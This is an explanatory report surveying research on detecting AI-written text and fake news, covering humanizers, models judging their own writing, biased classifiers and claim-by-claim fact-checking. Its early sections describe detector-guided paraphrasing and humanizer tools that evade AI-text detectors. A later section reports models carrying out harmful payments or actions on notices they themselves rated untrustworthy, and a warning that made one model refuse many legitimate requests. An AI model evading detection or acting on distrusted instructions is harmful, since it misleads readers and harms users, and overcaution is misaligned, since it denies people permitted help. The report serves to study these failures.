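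Asking a model for human-sounding prose doesn't necessarily help its text evade detection either. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had the small model Mistral-7B rewrite machine texts three times with instructions to make them sound more human. A classifier built on RoBERTa still flagged 95% of the rewrites. The rewriting had made the verbs more varied, although the human texts in the study had less varied verbs than the original machine texts. This is weak evidence that the detector is robust, though, because a detector that flags most formal prose will still flag it after a rewrite, and this one flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts.

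Guided rewriting uses a detector's scores to steer each choice of wording towards the human range. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), plain paraphrasing cut detection rates by about 30% on average, while guided paraphrasing cut them by 81% to 88%, depending on which detector supplied the scores. Guided paraphrasing also lowered detection rates for detectors not used in the rewriting. The detector RADAR lost only about two points in ARB when a model rewrote its own text, but Perrone and Romano cite another study in which rewriting aimed at RADAR cut its accuracy from 90.0% to 45.4%.

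Companies sell humanizers, tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Their developers rarely disclose how they work, and a humanizer's success in one test is a poor guide to its success in another. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that after one pass through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96% of machine-rewritten abstracts. Before that pass, Pangram had missed 13.5% to 19.4% of them and GPTZero 38.4% to 44.2%. Yet on a public leaderboard in October 2026, seven commercial detectors rated the output of a tool of the same name only 13% likely to be human on average. The texts and settings differed between the two tests, and the detectors may have too.

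### What humanizers do to the facts

Leaderboards for humanizers usually score how well a tool evades detectors and how closely its rewrite matches the original's overall meaning. A single wrong number or missing name barely changes the second score. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, therefore checked the details directly, using the October leaderboard's 33 machine-written texts and 11 commercial tools' rewrites of each. The texts included essays, blog posts, marketing copy, emails and news articles.

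Their program extracted three kinds of detail from each original: numbers and dates, names of people and organisations, and passages of at least three words in quotation marks. It then looked for each one in the rewrite. Of the 33 originals, 20 contained at least one such detail, and each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of those 20. On a different set of texts in September, the range was 19% to 50%.

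| Kind of detail | Number in the originals | Changed or dropped, from best to worst tool |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 56 | 2 to 13 |
| Names | 23 | 0 to 8 |
| Quoted passages | 15 | 11 to 15 |

Much of the damage was to quotations, but most of the quotations were not anyone's actual words. Six of the 15 were statements attributed to named people in two news articles. The other nine were text such as sample lines for requesting a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false. If only numbers and names are counted, each tool altered between 11% and 58% of the 19 documents that contained any, and ten of the 11 tools altered at least a fifth.

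Twenty documents per tool is too small a sample to rank the products reliably. For the two tools that altered 13 of their 20 documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%.

No human checked the program's judgements. The AI assistant that wrote the program validated it first, and a different AI system then reviewed 20 pairs of texts and agreed with 26 of the program's 31 flags. Two of the disputed flags were for exact conversions, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years". The program also missed real errors. One rewrite changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program passed it because the number 2 appeared elsewhere. The figures measure how many details survived, which is related to accuracy but not the same thing.

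An open humanizer with 12 billion parameters did better on numbers and names. Wang and colleagues ran four released versions of it on drafts based on material from US federal agencies, and each version kept at least 97% of both. But each version also reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quoted passages, although under their standard instructions the models were to keep quotations unchanged. Thirteen of the 18 passages were statements by named people, so a reader could attribute words to people who never said them.

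Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a tool evaded detectors and how well it preserved details. The rank correlation between the two was −0.46, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off, but the confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08. WriteHuman evaded detectors best and altered details in 13 of 20 documents, while UndetectedGPT came second and altered them in 7. Undetectable AI was the worst at evading detectors but still altered details in 11 documents, so tools that failed to fool detectors clearly weren't always accurate. Eleven tools are too few to rule out a moderate trade-off.

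### Detecting humanized text

Wang and colleagues also compared detectors on 92 passages by US federal agencies. LLMs had rewritten each passage in an exaggerated machine style, and the four versions of the open humanizer then rewrote the output. For every text, the researchers asked Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns a probability to each answer it is offered, "Who produced this text?" Jev separated the human originals from the humanized versions with an AUROC of 0.864. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and a classifier built on RoBERTa reached 0.65 to 0.69.

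This is a striking result for a model with no special training for the task, but its errors would cause problems in practice. When Wang and colleagues counted any probability above 50% as "AI", Jev flagged 80% of the humanized texts and 24% of the human originals. At a stricter threshold, where it flagged 5% of the originals, it caught 57% of the humanized texts, compared with 5% to 20% for the other detectors. These rates are generous to all five detectors because the researchers set the thresholds on the same texts they tested. Some of the 2026 originals may also have been written with help from AI.

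Here too, humanizing lowered one detector's AUROC and raised others'. Jev's fell from 0.943 to 0.864, while Binoculars' rose from 0.54 to 0.65 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.57 to 0.69. Jev's lead may not extend to other material, because Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did about as well as Jev in a pilot with 30 texts, including output from commercial humanizers. Wang and colleagues did not run Pangram or GPTZero on the federal passages.

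### Errors that a comparison can miss

Rewriting a story can defeat an authorship check without making the story more accurate, and it can introduce new errors. An editor who has the original could ask another model whether the meaning has changed, but that check also has weaknesses.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four models compared each altered passage with its original and judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. They then judged a second version that kept the altered sentence word for word but reworded everything around it. The share of planted changes they wrongly approved rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. DeepSeek's model rejected a change from "often" to "always" when the rest of the passage was unchanged, but approved it and described it as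 minor when the rest was reworded.

Google's Gemma, which had written the rewrites, approved more of the altered passages than any other judge, 61 of 77. This is poor evidence of a bias towards its own writing, because Gemma was also by far the most lenient judge when a single edit was the only change.

The rewording itself may have shifted the meaning further. A review of 24 rewrites found possible shifts in 20, even though Gemma had been told to keep every fact and qualification. Adding a short checklist to the judges' instructions, covering changes in certainty, frequency and scope, helped a great deal. Three of the four judges then approved at most one altered passage each, while Gemma still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist would make the judges reject a faithful paraphrase. The judges also had the original text, which someone reading a rewritten story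 online usually does not have.

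## Can a model recognise its own writing?

Anyone can paste a suspicious article into a chatbot and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. The chatbot will usually answer and give reasons, but it may be running the same model that wrote the article.

### What a chatbot does with the question

A chatbot generates its verdict the same way it generates any other text. It doesn't search a record of its past output or run a calculation like DetectGPT's. It tends to answer "machine" if that word is more likely than "human" to follow the question and the article. For most of the models in *Detecting the Machine*, researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly and turned them into a score.

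Some models lean towards one answer whatever the text. Llama 2 leaned so strongly towards "no" that its AUROC ranged from 0.363 to 0.705. When the researchers instead asked whether a person had written the text, and subtracted the model's average leaning, its AUROC without examples rose to 0.81. Early chatbots also leaned towards one answer. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT mistook about half of machine texts for human writing, while GPT-4 labelled about 95% of human texts as machine-written.

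A chatbot's explanations are a poor guide to whether its answers are right. Ji, Guo and colleagues had three people check such explanations in *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025). In a sample of 100 human texts, GPT-4o identified 78 correctly but gave a faulty explanation for 37 of those. In another case, a model took the technical vocabulary in a human-written passage on quantum entanglement as a sign of machine writing.

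Trained classifiers detect AI-written text better than chatbots do when the text resembles their training data. In *Detecting the Machine*, GPT-4o-mini scored each text on seven features, such as personal voice and formulaic phrasing. It reached an AUROC of 0.847 on a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, and 0.909 on a collection by people and Mistral-7B. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the ChatGPT collection reached 0.999 on other texts from the same collection.

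That lead shrinks on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained detectors on one collection and tested them on the other, AUROC typically fell by 0.05 to 0.30. RoBERTa still reached 0.966 in one direction, but a small neural network reached only 0.83 to 0.84, no better than GPT-4o-mini, which had no training for the task. Another classifier, DeBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.876 but labelled only 57.3% of texts correctly, because it still ranked most machine texts above human ones but its threshold no longer suited the new material.

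### Familiar phrasing or a normal style

A model might be good at spotting its own text because the words it chose are predictable to it. DetectGPT, which measures that predictability directly, works best when the scoring model also wrote the text. But when a chatbot is asked whether a text is fake, that predictability may not affect its answer. The chatbot might instead treat its own style as normal and rougher or odder writing as suspicious.

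Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, asked GPT-4o to judge whether a machine had written answers from a university programming course. Some answers were by students and some by GPT-4o itself. On longer reflective pieces, its verdict was "machine" in 63.8% of judgements of its own work and 16.8% of judgements of students' work. The pattern reversed on one-sentence answers about why some code was easy to read, where the figures were 30.4% for its own work and 66.7% for students' work. When GPT-4o had written its answers in the style of a student who makes typing errors, the figure for its own work dropped to 0.4%.

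The reversal fits the idea that a model treats its own style as normal, but doesn't prove it. Leinonen and Denny tested no other model, and GPT-4o might have misjudged another chatbot's short answers just as easily. The form of the question also mattered a great deal. In one coding exercise, GPT-4o gave an average 80% chance that its own code was machine-written, but answered yes only 5.3% of the time when it had to choose yes or no.

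### Fifteen models judge one another

To separate a model's skill at detection from any special sensitivity to its own text, researchers need many models that act as both writers and judges. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, used 15, which they sorted into three generations:

- **2023 to early 2024:** GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.
- **2024–25:** GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5.
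- **2026:** GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

The researchers took 1,000 human texts from a public collection and a matching prompt for each, such as a request to explain the ideal gas law. Each of the 15 models answered every prompt, usually in 150 to 300 words of plain prose, which produced 15,000 machine texts. Every model then judged all 16,000 texts as "human" or "machine" and explained each verdict. Of the 240,000 judgements requested, 233,428 were usable.

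The main measure was F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 machine texts and 1,000 human ones. If it flags 900 of the machine texts and 36 of the human ones, its precision is 96.2%, its detection rate is 90% and its F1 is 93.0%. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7% on the same texts, so a detector with a middling F1 may be no better than one that flags everything.

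In the table, self-detection is a model's F1 score when it wrote the machine texts itself. Matched cross-detection is its average F1 score when other models of the same generation wrote them.

| Generation of detector | Mean F1, all writers | False positive rate | Self-detection F1 | Matched cross-detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 22.8% | 13.0% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| 2024–25 | 52.5% | 36.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
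| 2026 | 93.1% | 3.6% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

The detector's age mattered far more than whether it was judging its own writing. The oldest models labelled most texts human and missed more than 80% of machine writing. The middle generation caught more but wrongly flagged over a third of human texts. These figures are averages, and individual models varied widely. Qwen2.5 labelled almost every text human and had a mean F1 of 2.5%, while GPT-4o reached 75.5%. Among the 2026 models, mean F1 ranged from 82.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 99.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

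Texts by newer models were also harder to detect. The 2026 detectors missed 13.4% of texts by their own generation, about twice the share they missed from older models. Their false positive rate of 3.6% is too high for routine screening. The human texts had been public since 2024, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training, which could have made those texts easier to recognise as human.

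### The exceptions

Seven of the 15 models showed a statistically significant difference between their own texts and those of other models from their generation, after a correction for the number of tests.

| Model | Self-detection F1 minus matched cross-detection F1, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.4 |
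| GLM-5.1 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −11.2 |

Some of these gaps have little to do with self-recognition. The other four models in Llama 3.3's generation also scored higher on Llama's texts than on any others from that generation, so its writing was probably easy to detect. Gemini's texts were likewise the hardest for three of the other 2026 models. DeepSeek-V3 is a better candidate for a real blind spot, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did about as well on its texts as on those of GLM-4 and GPT-4o.

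As a group, the middle generation was slightly less accurate at detecting its own texts, by 1.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.14). The other two generations showed no clear difference. Yuan and colleagues concluded that models have no systematic advantage or disadvantage with their own writing.

Their full results allow a rough check for a family effect, because four of the 2026 models judged texts by an older model from the same developer. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 scored within 0.1 points as well on their predecessors' texts as on texts by other models from that generation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about two points lower on its predecessor's texts and GLM-5.1 about three points lower, but most other 2026 models also found GLM-4's texts the hardest of their generation. For authorship detection, choosing a capable recent model would therefore help more than avoiding the suspected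 writer's family.

Nobody had paraphrased these texts or chosen them because they were false. Rewriting them would probably lower the scores, as it did for Jev, the general-purpose model that Wang and colleagues tried on humanized text. The results also don't show whether a model would notice that one of its own stories is untrue.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Ji and colleagues had reported a clear advantage for self-detection. They tested six models using the 1,000 human texts and writing prompts that Yuan and colleagues later reused. Average F1 was about 65% when a model judged its own texts and 59% when it judged the others'. Every model except GPT-4o mini did best on its own texts.

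With only six models, the choice of models matters. Nine of the 15 in the larger study scored at least slightly higher on their own texts than on those of their peers, so a smaller study could easily include mostly models of that kind. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 appear in both studies:

| Model | Own and others' texts in Ji and colleagues (F1) | Own and matched texts in Yuan and colleagues (F1) |
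|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.4% and 63.8% | 77.3% and 78.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 68.1% and 58.1% | 76.8% and 73.8% |

The two studies used different sets of other writers and different instructions. Yuan and colleagues told every writer to avoid headings, lists and other formatting, which removes habits that might identify a model. They also required each judge to answer with exactly "human" or "machine", while the earlier prompt didn't specify a form for the answer. Neither study tested whether these changes matter.

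Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier results were probably accidental or contained errors. Five of the six researchers also worked on the earlier study, so they are criticising largely their own work. Each comparison used 2,000 texts, so chance in the selection of texts is unlikely to have caused gaps as large as Llama's ten points. A difference in procedure or an error is more plausible.

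*Detecting the Machine* concluded that a model cannot reliably detect its own output, which contradicts the 2025 study. Its evidence comes from one small model, Mistral-7B, which wrote one of the benchmark's two collections. As a detector, Mistral-7B had an AUROC between 0.363 and 0.540. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.909 on Mistral's texts, so they were not especially hard to recognise.

Mistral may have failed simply because it is a weak detector. Two other models of about its size did little better than guessing when the researchers added labelled examples to the prompt, although neither had written the texts. An AUROC well below 0.5 also means that the scores tend to rank the texts in the wrong order. In the same benchmark, this problem in Llama 2 was traced to the way the question was set up, and Llama 2 did much better after a correction. The general conclusion doesn't follow without a corrected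 result for Mistral and a comparison with its performance on other models' texts.

### "Did you write this?"

A model can recognise that a text is machine-written without recognising it as its own. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models could recognise their own writing in a set of texts, a tenth of which came from each model. Asked "Did you write this?", the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

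When the models had to pick the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning often linked polished prose with these well-known families. Some wrong answers may reflect caution more than inability. GPT-5 once reasoned that it should answer "no" because claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea.

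Other tests have been more favourable. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 identified their own texts more often than chance, and links this ability to a tendency to rate those texts more highly. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues compared up to 21 models to find out why results differ so much. Models generally did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone, and their accuracy also varied with the kind of text, such as summaries or computer code.

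Much of the apparent self-recognition came from models claiming whichever text seemed better. A strong model paired with a weak one could therefore be right almost every time, while a weak model paired with a strong one did worse than chance. The gap in quality, measured by a public ranking based on people's votes, explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in a model's accuracy. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally ranked writer, 21 of 23 model set-ups still beat chance when shown pairs of texts, and 19 of 23 did when shown single texts, mostly by a small margin. The researchers didn't control for length, which may have revealed some of the writers.

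Developers can also train this ability. St. Amand and colleagues trained three fairly small models to recognise their own texts, using at most a few hundred examples, and the improvement generally carried over to other question formats and kinds of text. The same method also taught two of the models to claim another model's writing as their own.

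## Judging a story by its wording alone

A checker that sees only an article's text can use the article's style and whatever the checker learned about the subject in training. It can't look up whether a reported event, such as a chancellor's resignation, happened. Some of these checkers are classifiers trained on articles already labelled true or false. Others are general-purpose LLMs prompted for a verdict without a search tool.

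### Machine style as a shortcut

A classifier that learns who wrote its training articles, instead of which ones are true, can treat machine style as a sign of falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects the classification of true articles. They took celebrity and political stories from FakeNewsNet, a public collection of fact-checked articles. For each human-written fake, they gave ChatGPT the headline and a short description and had it invent a matching article. They trained ten classifiers on true articles by people, fakes by people and fakes by ChatGPT.

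Every machine-written article in the training set was therefore false. To find out whether the classifiers had learned to use this, the researchers also tested them on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows the share of celebrity articles that four of the classifiers labelled correctly.

| Classifier | True, by a person | False, by a person | False, by ChatGPT | True, paraphrased by ChatGPT |
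|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.9% | 78.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 52.6% |
| DeBERTa | 92.6% | 67.6% | 99.9% | 38.4% |
| ALBERT | 93.0% | 56.4% | 98.5% | 58.0% |

The classifiers caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes, but RoBERTa also flagged as fake about three-quarters of the true articles that ChatGPT had reworded. RoBERTa would have appeared highly accurate in a test without those reworded articles.

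When the researchers added paraphrased true articles to the training set, machine style no longer predicted falsehood. All ten classifiers then accepted at least 89% of paraphrased true celebrity articles and caught more of the human-written fakes. In a simpler experiment, the researchers restricted a basic statistical classifier to wording features that did not differ between human and machine fakes. This also raised its accuracy on human-written fakes, from 47.3% to 53.9%, but lowered its accuracy on ChatGPT's fakes from 95.8% to 86.5%.

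In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su and colleagues varied the mix of training articles, starting with a set written entirely by people. When they made a third of the fakes machine-written, RoBERTa's accuracy on machine-written fakes rose to around 99%, but its accuracy on paraphrased true news dropped abruptly. When all the training fakes were machine-written, it labelled most human-written fakes as real.

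Training on human-written articles alone gave the most balanced results. The classifier then separated true from false almost as well in machine-written text as in human-written text. Su and colleagues recommend this approach when the classifier will be used on the same kind of news it was trained on.

When the researchers moved the RoBERTa classifier from celebrity to political news, its accuracy on true human-written articles fell by 52 percentage points, while ALBERT's fell by only five. Training on equal numbers of all four kinds of article reduced RoBERTa's drop to 44 points, which still makes it useless for political news.

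Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how much a shortcut can reduce a classifier's accuracy. They had a small Llama model reword articles from 16 collections, then paired rewording with one label, true or fake, in the training set and with the other in the test set. BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 17.3%, and DeBERTa's from 80.2% to 11.2%. Scores so far below 50% mean that the classifiers had learned to judge articles by whether they had been reworded.

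The reversal was a deliberate worst case. When rewording had no link to truth, accuracy changed only slightly. Wan and colleagues also asked two small LLMs directly for verdicts. The reversal barely affected these models because they had not learned the misleading pattern, but they were right only 54% and 59% of the time even on the original articles.

### Misinformation in a calmer tone

Chen and Shu (2023) found in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* that misinformation written by an LLM can be harder to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. This sounds like the opposite of what Su, Zhuo and colleagues concluded the same year.

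They took false articles about politics, Covid-19 and celebrities and had ChatGPT produce three new versions of each. One was a plain paraphrase. Another was a rewrite that ChatGPT had to make more convincing, in a "serious, calm and informative" style. For the last, ChatGPT wrote a new article from the original's opening sentences. Chen and Shu trained no classifier. They asked LLMs whether each text was factual, and GPT-4 caught these shares:

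| Version of the false article | Politics | Covid-19 | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 48.6% | 52.7% | 3.8% |
| Paraphrase | 41.7% | 47.3% | 4.6% |
| More convincing rewrite | 34.8% | 46.5% | 5.3% |
| New article from the opening sentences | 22.0% | 27.5% | 5.1% |

GPT-4 caught a smaller share of the politics and Covid-19 stories with each step away from the original. Celebrity stories did not follow this pattern, and GPT-4 caught almost none of them in any version. It did better when asked to reason step by step, catching 62.6% of the original political articles and 41.6% of the new ones.

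The lowest row is the weakest evidence about style. ChatGPT worked only from the opening sentences, so the new articles may have lost false details that helped identify the originals as fake. The paraphrases and rewrites are fairer comparisons, and their effects are smaller.

Ten people recruited online showed a similar pattern, recognising 40.7% of the human-written political fakes, 38.4% of the paraphrases and 24.2% of the more convincing rewrites. Both people and GPT-4 did worst on articles for which Chen and Shu had asked ChatGPT for a piece of news, without mentioning falsehood, and it invented the details. People identified 9.6% of those articles as false and GPT-4 identified 10%.

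The collection contained no true articles, so Chen and Shu could not measure false positives. Some of the scores may be low because the models tend not to call any news false. In *From Deception to Detection*, Sallami, Chang and Aïmeur (2024) also found that LLMs caught LLM-written fakes less often than human-written ones, but their human-written material was only 50 headlines, 30 of them fake.

### Why both findings can hold

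Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained their classifiers on data in which all the machine-written text was false, so the classifiers treated machine style as evidence of falsehood. Chen and Shu's models had no such training. They may have treated an alarmist or clumsy style as suspicious. If so, a calm rewrite would have removed one of the few warning signs they had.

Suppose ChatGPT rewrites a hoax about the chancellor's resignation in the style of a news agency. One of the classifiers would probably flag it because it resembles ChatGPT's writing, while GPT-4 might well accept it because it resembles ordinary news. If the chancellor really had resigned and ChatGPT had rewritten a true report in the same style, both might give the same answers. The classifier would then be wrong and GPT-4 right, but neither would have established whether the chancellor had resigned.

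The studies also measured different things. Chen and Shu compared versions of the same false stories, while Su, Zhuo and colleagues included true stories, so their results also showed true stories being wrongly flagged as fake.

The labels in the training set are probably only part of the explanation. In the later study by Su and colleagues, classifiers trained only on human-written articles still tended to catch machine-written fakes more easily than human-written ones. Those classifiers could not have learned from their labels that machine text is false. Some features of ChatGPT's fakes may be stronger versions of features found in human-written fakes.

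### Fake news in a respectable style

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested both kinds of checker on the same restyled articles. They had an LLM rewrite false articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. All 13 checkers did worse. On political news, F1 scores fell from 87.4% to 76.2% for a RoBERTa classifier and from 69.6% to 42.1% for GPT-3.5, which had no training for the task. The largest drop was 38 points, for a Llama 2 model on a collection of articles from unreliable news sites.

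The LLMs' scores fell more than the trained classifiers' on political and celebrity news, which fits the idea that the LLMs were relying heavily on tone. The third collection showed no clear difference. Because Wu and colleagues restyled both true and false articles, the scores don't show how much of the drop came from missed fakes and how much from false alarms.

Their remedy, SheepDog, trains a classifier to give the same answer whatever the tone. For each training article, an LLM writes one version in a neutral or professional tone and another in a sensational or emotional tone. The classifier predicts whether each of the three versions is true, and training penalises it when the predictions differ:

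style penalty = ½ × [D(neutral, original) + D(sensational, original)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the classifier gives both versions the same probability of being fake, and grows as the two probabilities diverge. A second penalty applies when the prediction for the original is wrong, because otherwise the classifier could avoid the first penalty by giving every article the same answer. SheepDog also learns from an LLM's explanations of why the training fakes are false, such as a lack of credible sources.

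Wu and colleagues found that SheepDog withstood restyling better than existing detectors on all three collections. Like adding paraphrased true news to the training set, it trains the classifier on examples where the style changes but the label stays the same. But even a classifier that ignores tone completely has no information about events that happened after its training.

### Stored knowledge and local news

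An LLM may recognise a false story because it contradicts something the model learned in training. A competition at Penn State University in spring 2024 shows how much this depends on the story's subject. In the competition, described in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 110 participants used chatbots to create 252 fake news stories. Another 84 people each judged nine of the fakes mixed with nine real stories, without using the internet. The researchers later gave GPT-4o the same task.

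People and GPT-4o each recognised about 60% of the fakes. GPT-4o was much better at recognising real news, with 68% more correct answers on average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on real news. The comparison put the human readers at a disadvantage, because the organisers chose unusual true stories and warned readers that some would be fake, which probably made them too suspicious.

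GPT-4o caught only 29% of fake local news stories and Google's Gemini caught 46%, while people caught 67%. GPT-4o caught 76% of fake stories on global affairs. A model's training data is likely to include little of a town's news, so an invented council decision contradicts nothing the model has learned. The human judges came from the same university, and many would have known the area. Loth and colleagues similarly found that readers' expertise predicted their accuracy better than their political views did.

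Detection rates also varied with how people had made the fakes, though some of the groups were very small. GPT-4o caught 27% of the stories for which participants had asked a chatbot to add examples and specific details. It caught 77% of the stories that participants had revised by hand, while human judges caught 38% of those. Combining a model with a knowledgeable person could therefore catch fakes that either would miss alone, but the competition did not test this.

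### Newer models

By 2026, models had become much better at spotting stories that are false from beginning to end. For *Many Ways to Be Fake*, researchers made 6,798 fake articles, most of them with GPT-5 mini, from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. Some articles were entirely invented. Others altered a detail of a true claim, put a true claim in the wrong context, or surrounded a falsehood with accurate information. The researchers also had a model polish the drafts, for instance by adding more true facts or invented quotations from authorities.

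They then asked several LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to judge the stories. The best reasoning models caught nearly all the completely invented stories, but were much less reliable when the falsehood was a small part of a mostly accurate article. This weakness matters because a forger who starts from a real article produces this kind of fake. Like Chen and Shu's collection, this one contains only fakes, so it can't be used to measure how many true articles the same models would reject.

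Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, measured those false positives by having four models judge 1,421 true entertainment stories and 379 true stories about public affairs and crime, all from the celebrity part of FakeNewsNet.

| Model | True entertainment stories called fake | True public-affairs stories called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
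| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash | very few | very few |

The low rates for Claude and Gemini would mean more if Lai had also measured how many fakes they caught. Lai did so only for DeepSeek, which caught 51.3% of false entertainment stories.

Those figures make DeepSeek a poor filter for entertainment news. If 50 of 1,000 such articles were false, DeepSeek would catch about 26 and wrongly flag about 166 of the 950 true ones, so fewer than one in seven of its flags would be correct.

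Writing style does little to explain why the models are more likely to call entertainment news fake. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 true entertainment stories as hard news, keeping the claims the same. DeepSeek called 10% of the stories fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. The models' explanations suggest other reasons, though they may not reveal what actually produced a verdict. In about a third of a sample of false positives from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, the model treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and in about a quarter it treated entertainment journalism itself as untrustworthy.

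Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected about half of its repeated false positives without reducing the share of fakes it caught. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai ran the same prompt again, the model changed its verdict on 94 of the 249 true entertainment stories it had called fake, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation. Someone who checks a story with a chatbot only once could get an answer that a second attempt would reverse.

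### When a model acts on a story it distrusts

A checker can rate a story's credibility instead of giving a yes or no. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs rated the credibility of machine-generated narratives and genuine information on a scale from 1 to 7. The genuine items scored higher, but by only 0.38 to 0.62 points. In another test, the gap between archived false claims and credible news was 2.09 to 2.43 points. Two of the three models were the same in both tests.

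Two people audited 150 of the generated narratives and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. The researchers had prompted models for misleading stories, then kept those that another model rated as credible and likely to be shared. This process mostly selected plausible statements that were true or that nobody could check. High ratings for such statements may well be correct, so the small gap doesn't show that the models failed to notice machine-written falsehoods.

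In a separate test, Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices, such as schedule changes or payment demands. Five models rated each notice. A simulated user then asked them to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages and calendar entries. Even when a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

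Much of this happened because the models were obeying the user. When the user forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the rate for distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27% on average. The models also lacked the information to check many of the notices about schedules and locations. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for payments or login details but acted on 48% of the notices about logistics, which it had rated only 1.7 on average.

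The models took harmful actions more often when they weren't first asked for a rating, by 15 percentage points on average. A general warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it could also make a model too cautious. With the warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%.

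## Checking claims against evidence

A checker that searches for documents about the chancellor can often find out whether he resigned last Monday. Most automated systems that do this follow a similar procedure, adapted from how professional fact-checkers work.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose that on Wednesday, 12 August 2026, a reader gives a checker this invented paragraph:

> Chancellor Friedrich Merz resigned on Monday after his party withdrew its support. He had taken office in May 2025. "I can no longer lead this government," he told reporters in Berlin. Economists at the Bundesbank put the cost of the crisis at €4 billion.

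The checker works through five steps:

1. It splits the text into atomic claims, which are single statements that it can check separately. The first sentence contains two.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "He" becomes "Friedrich Merz", and "Monday" becomes "10 August 2026".
3. It turns each claim into one or more search queries.
4. It retrieves documents, usually from the web, and picks out the passages that bear on the claim.
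5. It compares the claim with those passages and answers true, false or undecided.

| Claim | What the search might find | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Merz resigned as German chancellor on 10 August 2026 | Reports of him at work as chancellor on 11 August | False |
| His party, the CDU, withdrew its support | Articles about quarrels in the party, but none about this | Undecided |
| Merz took office in May 2025 | The government's website, which confirms it | True |
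| Merz told reporters, "I can no longer lead this government" | No match for the quotation | Undecided |
| Bundesbank economists put the cost of the crisis at €4 billion | No such estimate among the bank's publications | Undecided |

An editor would call this article false because its main claim, the resignation, is false. A program needs a rule for combining the five answers, and the obvious one, averaging them, works badly here. FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 for grading biographies written by LLMs, reports the share of a text's atomic claims that Wikipedia supports. The article scores one out of five, or 20%. If a forger adds eight true statements about Merz's career, the score rises to nine out of 13, or 69%, although the resignation is still false. Averaging makes sense for a biography, where the text doesn't depend on any single claim.

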